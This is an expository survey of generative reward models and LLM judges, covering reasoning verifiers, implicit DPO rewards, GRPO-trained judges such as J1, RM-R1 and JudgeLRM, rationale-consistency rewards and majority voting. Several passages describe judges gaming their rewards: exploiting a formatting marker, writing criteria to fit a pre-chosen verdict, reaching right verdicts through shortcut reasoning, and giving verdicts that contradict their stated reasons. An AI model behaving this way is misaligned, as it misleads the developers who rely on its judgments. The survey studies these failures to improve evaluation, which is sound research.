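One published example shows how a rationale can help a verifier catch an error. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. A solution divides the 90 minutes by the total of 7.5 hours and concludes that editing took 12% of her time. The scalar verifier scored this solution 0.84. The reasoning verifier identified the mixed units, calculated the correct answer of 20%, and gave an average score of 0.25. But the same rationale also marked an earlier step as wrong for not converting 90 minutes to 1.5 hours, although the solution had done so correctly.

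### Choosing between two answers

Mahan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on labelled pairs. When the model answers without reasoning first, the loss is −log p(correct letter | question, both answers). They point out that such a model can replace a scalar one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if p is the probability that one answer is preferred, log(p / (1 − p)) is its reward minus the other answer's, so a probability of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of 0.41. But the generative model doesn't require each answer to have a fixed reward of its own.

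For the reasoning version, they sampled rationales from the model itself. They then compared fine-tuning on only the rationales with correct verdicts to DPO on both correct and incorrect ones. They trained each model on either UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests, or UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench. The generative models' scores use majority votes over 32 samples.

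| Model | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench reasoning questions after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with reasoning | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Scalar | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Generative, no reasoning | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Generative, reasoning and DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

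In Mahan and colleagues' comparison, the generative models had no advantage on data like their training data, and the reasoning model was about four points behind on UltraInteract. But after training on UltraInteract, the scalar model did worse than guessing on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The generative model without reasoning did better, but still scored almost six points below the untrained model it started from. Only the model with reasoning and DPO improved on its starting point, and it scored 75.0% on RewardBench's other questions, below the prompted model's 78.0%.

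Reasoning alone wasn't enough, since fine-tuning the model on its own correct rationales gave 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than prompting. Training on rationales that a model wrote to fit a verdict it knew was correct matched DPO on held-out pairs but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that these rationales were too unlike what the judge would write. Xu and colleagues make the same argument for training without a teacher.

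Their test with GPT-4 as teacher supports this explanation. A judge trained only on GPT-4's rationales scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench. A judge trained first on GPT-4's rationales and then on its own scored 71.7% and 78.3%. But when the first rationales came from Llama-3.1-70B, further rounds of training on the judge's own rationales lowered its RewardBench score from 77.1% to 63.4%, so the source of the text can't fully explain the results.

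### Do generative models generalize better?

The claim that generative reward models generalize better than scalar ones does not separate the effects of three differences: whether the reward comes from a word's probability, whether the model reasons before judging, and whether it is given both answers at once.

*GRAM* (2025) offers some support for generative models that don't reason. The scalar model did better on 1,000 test pairs from the training source, but the generative model did better on 3,000 pairs from RewardBench. That lead might come from comparing answers side by side, since the generative model reads both answers together and a scalar model reads them separately. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation, since their verifiers all read one solution at a time, and the generative and scalar ones performed almost equally well without reasoning. A result from Mahan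 and colleagues counts against it, because PairRM, an earlier scoring model that also reads both answers together, did worse on RewardBench than the generative model without reasoning.

The evidence for models that reason is stronger, but confounded. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar model and a generative model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same pairs. The generative model ranked answers much better on two outside benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of its lead disappeared when its token probabilities served as rewards for training a policy. The dataset also contained human-written rationales, which the scalar model could not use.

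Related evidence comes from value models, which predict during reinforcement learning how well an unfinished solution will turn out. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a generative value model had modestly lower error than a scalar one on familiar mathematics problems. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, it had less than half the scalar model's error.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a hybrid that writes a critique and then produces its score through an output layer. A fairer test would compare this hybrid with a token-probability model trained on the same critiques, so that any remaining difference would come from how they produce the score. So far, the claim seems fairly well supported for models that reason and also learn from their wrong judgments, but little evidence supports it for token probabilities alone.

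### Why implicit reward models depend on wording

A reward can also come from the probability of the answer itself, but this kind of reward generalizes quite differently. Training an ordinary chatbot, rather than a judge, with DPO defines an implicit reward model. As in the DPO loss, an answer's reward is β times the change in its log-probability since training began. The model never answers a question about the answer's quality. Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than scalar models do. Razin, Lin and colleagues set out to explain why in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026).

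They first found that an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, which counts against a popular explanation that its task is harder because it must learn both. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the scalar model, but failed to write a single valid route itself.

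Their own explanation starts from how a single training step on one pair changes the reward of some other answer. If the model's internal states stay fixed, a scalar model's reward changes in proportion to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h is the internal state for the other answer, and h⁺ and h⁻ are those for the better and worse answers in the pair. An answer with a similar meaning tends to have a similar internal state, so it gains reward even if it shares no words with the better answer.

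For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each answer, and each pair has its own coefficient. For a token from the better answer, the coefficient is

ρ = [1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0] − p(new token) − p(trained token) + overlap

Each probability is for one answer's token at the other answer's position. The overlap is the sum, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of a token's probability at one position times its probability at the other. Suppose both answers begin "Benjamin", and the model gives "pays" a probability of 0.5 and "owes" 0.4 as the next word. The overlap is about 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. After a training step on a better answer with "pays", the coefficient for another answer with "pays" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41. For an answer with "owes", it is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49. Training on one good answer can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase,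 because raising the probability of "pays" lowers the probability of "owes".

In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then reworded the answers. The scalar models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. The researchers then trained each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as both types, this time letting training change the models' internal states.

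| Training data | Test | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Same subject, different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scalar models did better with new wording, as the theory predicts. But the implicit models trained on chat were ten points better on mathematics and code. The theory doesn't explain this result, and Razin and colleagues leave it as an open question.

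Their argument also covers generative models that answer "Yes" or "No". In an appendix, they show that a training step changes such a model's reward mainly through the internal states, as with a scalar model. The guarantee is a little weaker because the coefficient on the worse answer can take the wrong sign. In experiments, these models also ranked the reworded answers perfectly and were less sensitive to wording than implicit models. These results group Yes/No verifiers with scalar models but don't show that they generalize better.

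The argument only partly applies to verifiers that reason. It covers prompts that include a rationale but treats that text as given, while a reasoning verifier must also learn to generate it token by token. Dependence on wording could return at that step. The poor RewardBench results of models trained on rationales written to fit the verdict are somewhat consistent with this.

### Ties, collapsed probabilities and missing verdicts

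A scalar reward model can output almost any number, so two answers rarely tie. A judge that writes a score from 1 to 5 will give many answers the same score, often a 3 or a 4. Token probabilities restore the finer differences, at least when the judge writes no reasoning. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains verifiers that write no rationale and uses their confidence as a graded reward.

Much of this detail disappears again when the verifier reasons before it answers. Once it has written that a solution is wrong, it is almost certain to answer "No", and Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that the probabilities often collapse in this way. The examples from Zhang and colleagues seem to show the same pattern. The song-editing solution got 0.2498, almost exactly what 8 certain votes for "Yes" out of 32 would give, and a wrong algebra solution got 0.438, which matches 14 out of 32. If the individual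 votes are nearly all 0 or 1, their average can take only about 33 different values.

A probability also measures confidence rather than quality, since a judge can be 99% sure that one cover letter is only slightly better than another. Wang, Zhu and colleagues add that pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A scalar model can't produce such a cycle because its rewards put all the answers in one order. Their method rewards each answer for every comparison it wins, which would leave these three tied at one win each. They therefore break the cycle first by dropping the verdicts with the fewest votes.

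Reading probabilities avoids the parsing failures that made Vicuna-13B unreliable as a prompted judge, because "Yes" always has some probability. But that probability may mean little if the model was about to write something else. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" 0.01, with the other 0.97 on tokens that begin a long explanation. Normalizing over the two answers gives a reward of 0.67, even though the model was unlikely to write either. A reasoning verifier can also stop or reach its length limit before the verdict. The developer then has no probability to read and must choose a default reward or sample again.

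## Reinforcement learning for judges that reason

DPO usually trains a judge on a batch of stored judgments, which resemble the judge's current output less and less as training changes it. In reinforcement learning, the judge is the policy, so it keeps learning from judgments it has just written.

Reinforcement learning for a reasoning judge needs only pairs of responses labelled to show which is better. A short program compares the verdict at the end of each judgment with the label and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This works even for cover letters, where no program can calculate which letter is better, because the program only has to check whether the verdict matches the label. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the reasoning improves only if better reasoning leads to more correct verdicts.

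### Eight judgments of one pair

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024 and first served to train models on mathematics. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second model to predict how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO samples a group of judgments for the same prompt and uses their average reward instead. The advantage of judgment i, with reward r_i, is

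A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of the bookshop pair, and five correctly choose the $280 answer. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each right judgment gets an advantage of 0.375 / 0.484 = +0.77, and each wrong one gets −0.625 / 0.484 = −1.29. The advantages depend on how many of the eight are right:

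| Right judgments out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.625 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard pair therefore has a large effect on training, as does a rare failure on an easy one. The judge learns nothing from a pair on which all eight judgments agree, just as DPO can't use a pair unless it has both a correct and an incorrect judgment.

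Every token in a judgment gets that judgment's advantage A. GRPO then raises the average, over all tokens, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the judge generated it, and "clip" keeps ρ within ε of 1. With A = 0.77 and ε = 0.2, making a token 10% more likely raises the first term from 0.77 to 0.85. Past 20%, the term stays at 0.93, which removes the incentive to raise the probability further based on one sample. KL measures how far the judge has drifted from its starting model, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

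GRPO also handles lucky guesses better than rejection sampling, which keeps their rationales as training data. Under GRPO, a rationale with no bearing on the verdict gets a positive advantage when the guess is right and a negative one when it is wrong. These cancel on average, so lucky guesses add noise to training but don't systematically reinforce worthless rationales.

### Three recipes

Three papers from spring 2025 applied GRPO to judges. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges that write their own criteria. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small judges that score both answers from 1 to 10.

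| | J1 | RM-R1 | JudgeLRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Llama, 8B and 70B | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B |
| Training pairs | 22,000 | about 73,000 | 100,000 |
| Source of labels | Built into the pairs | Existing preference datasets | GPT-4's scores |
| Teacher's reasoning first | No | Yes, 8,700 examples | No |
| Reward | 1 or 0 | +1 or −1 | −2.5 to 4.2, in four parts |

J1's pairs come from 17,000 WildChat requests and 5,000 mathematics problems, and none were labelled by hand. For WildChat, the worse answer responds to an altered version of the request, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, and for mathematics it is a solution with the wrong result.

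RM-R1's training starts with distillation, which here means fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first judged the pairs and got about a quarter wrong, mostly on hard chat questions. OpenAI's o3 then corrected the reasoning for those pairs, given the faulty version and the right verdict. About a quarter of the examples are therefore rationales written to fit a known verdict, the kind that generalized badly for Mahan and colleagues. RM-R1 then undergoes reinforcement learning on another 64,000 pairs. The researchers skipped distillation for other versions, built on Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

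The researchers first dropped all the pairs from one source, which made up about 30% of their main dataset. Every rejected answer in that source contained a formatting marker that no accepted answer had, so a judge could have earned the full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker.

JudgeLRM's reward has more parts, most of which compare the judge's scores for two answers with GPT-4's. The judge gets 1 point for correct formatting, and 2 for ranking the answers as GPT-4 did or −1.5 for ranking them differently. It gets another 1 for matching both scores exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the errors add up to at most 2. It gets a final 0.2, as a reward for confidence, if the ranking is right and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 gave the answers 8 and 4, a judge that gives them 8 and 4 gets 4.2 points, 8 and 5 gets 3.6, 9 and 4 gets 3.8, and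 5 and 8 gets −0.5. An error that widens the gap can get more points than an error of the same size that narrows it, so the reward slightly encourages overconfidence.

### How much of the gain comes from reinforcement

The cleanest comparison for J1 is with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with two rounds of DPO. EvalPlanner's prompt asks for an evaluation plan first, but J1 scored about the same when given a similar prompt, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the difference between the two judges. PPE is a large benchmark of answer pairs, one part labelled by human votes and another with checkable answers. The JudgeBench figures are consistent accuracy.

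| Benchmark | 8B untrained | 8B DPO | 8B J1 | 70B untrained | 70B DPO | 70B J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 56.4% | 55.5% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 54.7% | 53.0% | 59.2% | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| RewardBench | 69.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 54.0% | 68.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 32.3% | 30.2% | 42.0% | 48.6% | 56.6% | 60.0% |

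For the 8B judge, reinforcement learning clearly beat DPO. At 70B its lead was small, and DPO was slightly ahead on RewardBench. Training mostly made the 70B judge better at finding errors. It gained 7.2 points on checkable answers but only 0.4 on human votes.

One of J1's ablations gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary by chance. Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts to the 8B judge's reward. If that changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1, standard GRPO produces the same advantages, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. When five of eight judgments are right, for example, both schemes give the right ones +0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29. Yet the judge's score fell by 2.6 points on RM-Bench, rose by 2.9 on JudgeBench, and fell by 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs. A gap of a few points between two training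 runs, such as J1's lead over DPO at 70B, is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

RM-R1's ablation adds one ingredient at a time to Qwen2.5-32B and reports accuracy on RewardBench:

| Version | RewardBench | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.8% | – |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 89.5% | +3.7 |
| Judge also writes criteria | 90.1% | +0.6 |
| Judge also sorts questions into chat and reasoning | 90.8% | +0.7 |
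| Distillation before reinforcement learning | 91.4% | +0.6 |

Reinforcement learning supplied two thirds of the gain, though Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient alone. Distillation raised scores on ordinary chat from 92.3% to 95.3% but lowered them on reasoning from 96.3% to 95.2%, although they write that it helped on every axis. Stability may be a better argument for distillation. The 14B model's reward rose steadily with distillation but dropped sharply near the end of training without it. These results don't show whether distillation also makes a judge better at training a policy.

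The reverse ablation, distillation without reinforcement learning, is harder to interpret because the full recipe also used 64,000 more pairs. The distilled model averaged 79.2% over three benchmarks, and the full recipe averaged 81.2%. A control that fine-tuned the distilled model on the verdicts of the whole dataset reached only 77.8%, which suggests that more data alone didn't produce the gain. However, the control also stopped writing its reasoning, so it changed two things at once.

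*RM-R1* also gives a theoretical argument for reinforcement learning. Suppose that preferring the longer answer gives the right verdict on 99% of the filtered examples used for distillation, but on only 90% of all pairs. A judge that relies on length then loses almost nothing in distillation, but loses a tenth of its reward in reinforcement learning. The argument requires that the training pairs include cases where the shortcut fails. The pairs with the telltale marker included no such cases, so reinforcement learning would have rewarded the shortcut every time.

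JudgeLRM compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning directly, using the same 7B base model and the same pairs. On PandaLM's human-labelled test set, the base model agreed with people 64.0% of the time, the fine-tuned judge 73.6%, and JudgeLRM 78.3%. On JudgeLM's test set, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, the figures were 76.9%, 82.0% and 83.7%. Encouragingly, the lead over fine-tuning was wider on human labels than on those from GPT-4, the teacher. But the lead may come partly from the order of the output, since JudgeLRM reasons before scoring, while the one published output from the fine-tuned judge gives the scores before the explanation.

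Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helps most when judging requires reasoning. The reinforcement-learning judge's lead over the fine-tuned judge in F1 (a score that balances precision and recall) ranged from zero on office software requests to 4.5 points on entertainment requests. A prompted model had rated 7% of the office pairs and 29% of the entertainment pairs as needing reasoning. The trend is clear, but it is based on only five categories.

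Adding a small bonus for longer reasoning left agreement with people unchanged and lowered F1 by almost four points. Removing the rewards for matching GPT-4's scores cut agreement from 78.3% to 75.8%. When tied pairs were excluded from the test set, agreement fell only from 83.6% to 82.4%, so those rewards seem to help mainly with recognizing ties.

### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

An ordinary 1-or-0 reward does little against position bias. When the judge can't tell which of two answers is better, always picking the first is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it earns an average reward of 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The fine-tuning loss does penalize this bias.

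Whitehouse and colleagues therefore tried a stricter rule. They put both orders of a pair in the same training batch and gave a reward of 1 only if the judge was right in both. Always picking the first answer now earns 0, and guessing independently at random in each order earns 0.25 on average. These are the results for the 8B judge on the checkable part of PPE. The "wrong in both" figures are 100% minus the other two outcomes.

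| Training | Accuracy in one order | Right in both | Wrong in both | Contradicts itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.2% | 25.7% | 44.1% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.3% | 38.3% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Each pair in both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 24.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, with the stricter reward | 58.4% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 28.7% |

Showing both orders barely changed anything here. The stricter reward cut contradictions by eight points, but accuracy in a single order stayed about the same, so the judge hadn't become better at telling good answers from bad. Of the pairs that no longer got contradictory verdicts, about three fifths were now judged right in both orders and two fifths wrong in both.

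This follows from the reward, because a judge that can't tell which answer is better does best by applying any rule that ignores the order, such as choosing the longer answer. If that rule is right on half the pairs, it earns 0.5, twice as much as guessing. The stricter reward could therefore replace position bias with some other bias, and consistency figures alone wouldn't reveal it. The J1 models with the headline results used both orders without the stricter reward.

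The other way to avoid position bias is to judge one answer at a time. Pointwise J1 learns from the same pairs but scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, and both judgments get a reward of 1 if the better answer scores higher. The developers therefore don't need to collect absolute scores, which are harder to get than preferences. The 8B version scored the right answer higher on 53.8% of the PPE pairs and tied on 9.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues count this as a clear improvement over the pairwise judge's 43.9%, but the pairwise judge can lose credit by contradicting itself when the answers are swapped, and the pointwise judge can't. If the pointwise judge's ties count as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost exactly the pairwise judge's accuracy in one order.

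Ordinary rewards can also reduce contradictions. JudgeLRM was trained without an order reward, yet it gave the same verdict in both orders on 84.5% of JudgeLM pairs, up from 77.1% for its base model. The remaining bias shifted from the first answer to the second. The base model favoured the first answer on 13.0% of pairs and the second on 9.9%, while JudgeLRM favoured the first on 5.4% and the second on 10.1%.

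### Criteria that the judge writes for itself

RM-R1 prompts the judge to first classify each question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, such as the bookshop sum, the judge solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its solution. For chat, it writes criteria, gives each a percentage weight, justifies the weights and then applies them. The generative reward model of Liu and colleagues, also trained with reinforcement learning, writes its principles in a similar way.

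In a published example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and the other explains seven. A judge trained without distillation gave relevance a weight of 40%, with 30% each for comprehensiveness and clarity, and chose the list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight, at 40%, and chose the explained answer, partly because the list included "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss", which it called atypical. RM-R1's criteria are better, but its objection to vision loss is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and vision loss is a known complication.

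The measured benefit of self-written criteria is small. They added 0.6 points in the RM-R1 ablation, and J1 did not improve consistently when its prompt asked for an evaluation plan. J1 also began writing criteria and reference answers under a simpler prompt that only suggested them. These rewards don't depend on whether the criteria's weights are sensible or whether the judge followed them, so a judge could choose the winner first and then write criteria to suit it.

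### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Rewarding only the verdict can reinforce poor reasoning. GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage, so when the verdict is right, false statements in the reasoning become more likely along with the true ones. If a superficial cue such as neat formatting predicts the label nearly as well as careful checking does, checking earns little extra reward.

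In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues tried to measure the problem and train against it. They call it "deceptive alignment", a term AI safety researchers use for a model that hides its aims during training, but their evidence is about shortcuts and does not suggest concealment.

The test set for rationale consistency comes from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences in writing. GPT-5 broke each explanation into separate, specific reasons and discarded vague ones such as "overall better". The test set has 1,000 pairs with three to seven reasons each. The judge being tested lists five reasons before its verdict, and another model matches them one to one with the human reasons and scores each match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the total score divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all pairs.

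For example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. People comparing two sets preferred the second because the first omitted the product's name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, though they noted that the second left out a requested idea. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second set, but three of o3's reasons matched the human ones and none of o3-mini's did. o3-mini praised the emojis and labels, and accepted the heading's claim that the adverts were under 100 characters.

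Among 19 recent models, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 overall, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models scored about 0.4 on rationale consistency. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how well one person's list of reasons would match another's, because people also give different reasons for the same choice. The matching seems sound, because replacing the matching model with DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the scores.

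### Rewarding the reasons

In training, the judge lists as many reasons as it likes, with the most important first. The reward for its reasons is their average precision, a measure from search engine research that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list:

average precision = (sum of P@k over every position k that holds a match) / (number of human reasons)

P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match a human one. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge lists five, of which the first, second and fifth match. The sum is 1 + 1 + 3/5 = 2.6, and the reward is 2.6 / 4 = 0.65. If the three matches were in positions three to five, the reward would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36.

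The final reward is the average precision multiplied by the outcome reward of 1 or 0, so a judge earns nothing for a wrong verdict or for a right verdict without a matching reason. *EnGRICH* instead adds its bonus for good reasons to the reward for the verdict, so a right verdict always earns something.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with this reward and two with the outcome reward alone, keeping everything else the same.

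| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, outcome only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, outcome only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, outcome × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

They then used each version of the larger judge to train a policy and tested the policies on Arena-Hard v2, where a prompted judge scores the responses. On creative writing, the policy trained with the new reward scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the outcome-only reward. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

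### Do the results support the diagnosis?

According to the diagnosis, rewarding a judge only for its verdicts makes its reasons worse, and worse reasons make its verdicts less reliable on new material. The evidence for the first claim is good. The table below gives rationale consistency on the HelpSteer3 test set and on 207 creative-writing pairs from different annotators.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
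|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Outcome × reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

The outcome-only judge got worse on both sets. A separate check makes it less likely that its matches dropped because it had found other, equally valid reasons. DeepSeek-R1 labelled common flaws in the judges' reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the outcome-only reward, but was almost zero with the combined reward. The outcome-only judge also moved from pointing out specific errors to making general remarks, such as that one answer was more detailed.

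The second part has weaker support. During training, both judges earned nearly the same outcome reward, so the degraded reasons barely lowered the outcome-only judge's reward on familiar data. Its lower scores on RM-Bench and JudgeBench are consistent with its shortcuts failing on unfamiliar questions. The JudgeBench gaps of 9.1 and 6.3 points also look too large to be chance, given the variation between J1's runs.

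But the combined reward also gives the judge richer feedback, which could explain the gain even if shortcuts were never the problem. When all eight judgments of a pair are right, an outcome reward gives them all the same score, and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Average precision still ranks them, so the judge keeps learning from easy pairs. Human reasons also carry far more information than a single label.

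The creative-writing scores add to the doubt, because the combined reward raised rationale consistency there only from 0.239 to 0.253. On unfamiliar material, the reward mostly prevented a decline and did little to make the judge's reasoning more like people's. RM-Bench and JudgeBench have no human rationales for comparison, so the gains there can't be attributed to better rationales.

The researchers also rewarded the reasons alone, and the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasons. A judge can evidently list the reasons people would give without basing its verdict on them. The combined reward requires good reasons and a right verdict in the same judgment, but it doesn't test whether the reasons led to the verdict. A direct test would be to replace one of the judge's reasons with its opposite and check whether the verdict changes.

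## Spending more computation on each judgment

Once a judge can reason, its users can often make it more accurate by spending more computation on each verdict, without further training. They can let it reason for longer, sample several judgments and combine them, or use a second model to pick the better judgments.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a judge picks the better answer with probability 0.7 on every pair, and each sample is independent of the others. A majority of five samples is right when at least three are:

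10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Another judge might always be wrong on 20% of pairs, perhaps because the worse answer is longer, and right with probability 0.875 on the others. Its accuracy on a single sample is also 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. A majority of five votes is right with probability 0.984 on the other pairs, which raises overall accuracy to only 0.8 × 0.984 = 0.787, and more votes cannot raise it above 0.8.

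| Votes | Every pair at 0.7 | Always wrong on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.766 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.787 |
| 15 | 0.950 | just under 0.800 |

Taking a majority vote over several samples reduces the noise in a judge's verdicts but leaves any bias the samples share. Voting can also lower accuracy. On a pair where each sample is right with probability 0.3, a majority of five is right only 16% of the time.

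Repeated samples from the same judge seem to share many of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lets a judge's chance of being right vary from pair to pair and summarizes the variation as a correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the samples are independent, and at ρ = 1 they are either all right or all wrong on each pair. On LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs that tests instruction following, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for juries drawn from a single Qwen3 model, and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models. Under this kind of model, taking five votes from a judge with 70% accuracy would give 70.0% accuracy at ρ = 0.95 and 70.7% at ρ = 0.68.

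A panel of different models helps more, but less than its size suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth 3.5 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the panel past 1 / 0.21 = 4.8. Among the most accurate frontier models the correlation was 0.56, even though they came from different providers. The best majority votes came from mixing frontier models with open-weight ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge beat the whole panel, because the weaker judges mostly repeated one another's errors.

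### How DeepSeek-GRM works

Liu and colleagues designed their generative reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, to benefit from repeated sampling. Its main version is based on Google's Gemma-2-27B. The model writes new principles for each judgment, often with percentage weights, so it may judge the same answers on different qualities from one sample to the next.

A preliminary experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, untrained Gemma scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with its own. It scored 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. Part of the last gain may have come from hints about the right answers, since the researchers seem to have chosen those principles using the labels of the test questions.

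The first of two training stages is fine-tuning on 1.07 million general instruction examples and 186,000 judgments written by an earlier DeepSeek model. The researchers used rejection sampling with three judgments per question, and dropped a question if all three were right, because it was too easy. They also sampled one judgment per question with the best answer named in the prompt, and kept it if its scores agreed with that hint. The critiques in these hinted judgments sometimes lacked real analysis, especially on reasoning tasks.

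The second stage is GRPO on 237,000 examples, with four judgments per group. A judgment earns 1 if it scores the best answer strictly higher than every other answer, and −1 if not. When there is only one answer to judge, the score must match its label, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The researchers did not reward correct formatting. They instead used a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the judge collapsed on some types of question when the penalty was weak.

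The model learns some of the same things in both stages. The table gives accuracy averaged over RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Each version writes one judgment, always choosing the most likely next token.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| General instructions only | 66.1% |
| Instructions and sampled judgments | 68.8% |
| Instructions, then reinforcement learning | 68.7% |
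| Both stages in full | 69.9% |
| Both stages, without principles | 67.5% |

### Adding up the scores

Each judgment scores an answer from 1 to 10, so the sum of eight scores ranges from 8 to 80. This makes ties rarer. Unlike a majority vote, summing also gives a strong preference for one answer more weight than a slight preference for the other.

The meta reward model filters the sampled judgments before the vote. It is a scalar model, also built from Gemma-2-27B, that predicts whether a judgment's verdict is correct. It was trained on judgments that the researchers had already checked against the labels. By default it keeps the half of the samples with the highest predictions, and their scores count equally in the vote.

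In one published example, a judge compares two programs meant to compute a number sequence, and only the second is correct. In the first judgment, it reports the same kind of mistake in both and gives each an 8. In the next two, it sees the programs in reverse order and scores the correct one higher, by 9 to 5 and by 10 to 7. The totals are 20 for the wrong program and 27 for the correct one. The meta reward model scores the first judgment −15.8 and the others 1.3 and 1.7, which clearly identifies the bad judgment.

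| Judgments | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, most likely tokens | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| 1, sampled at random | 85.2% | 62.4% | 59.5% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| 8, summed | 87.7% | 64.9% | 60.3% | 69.5% | 70.6% |
| 32, summed | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
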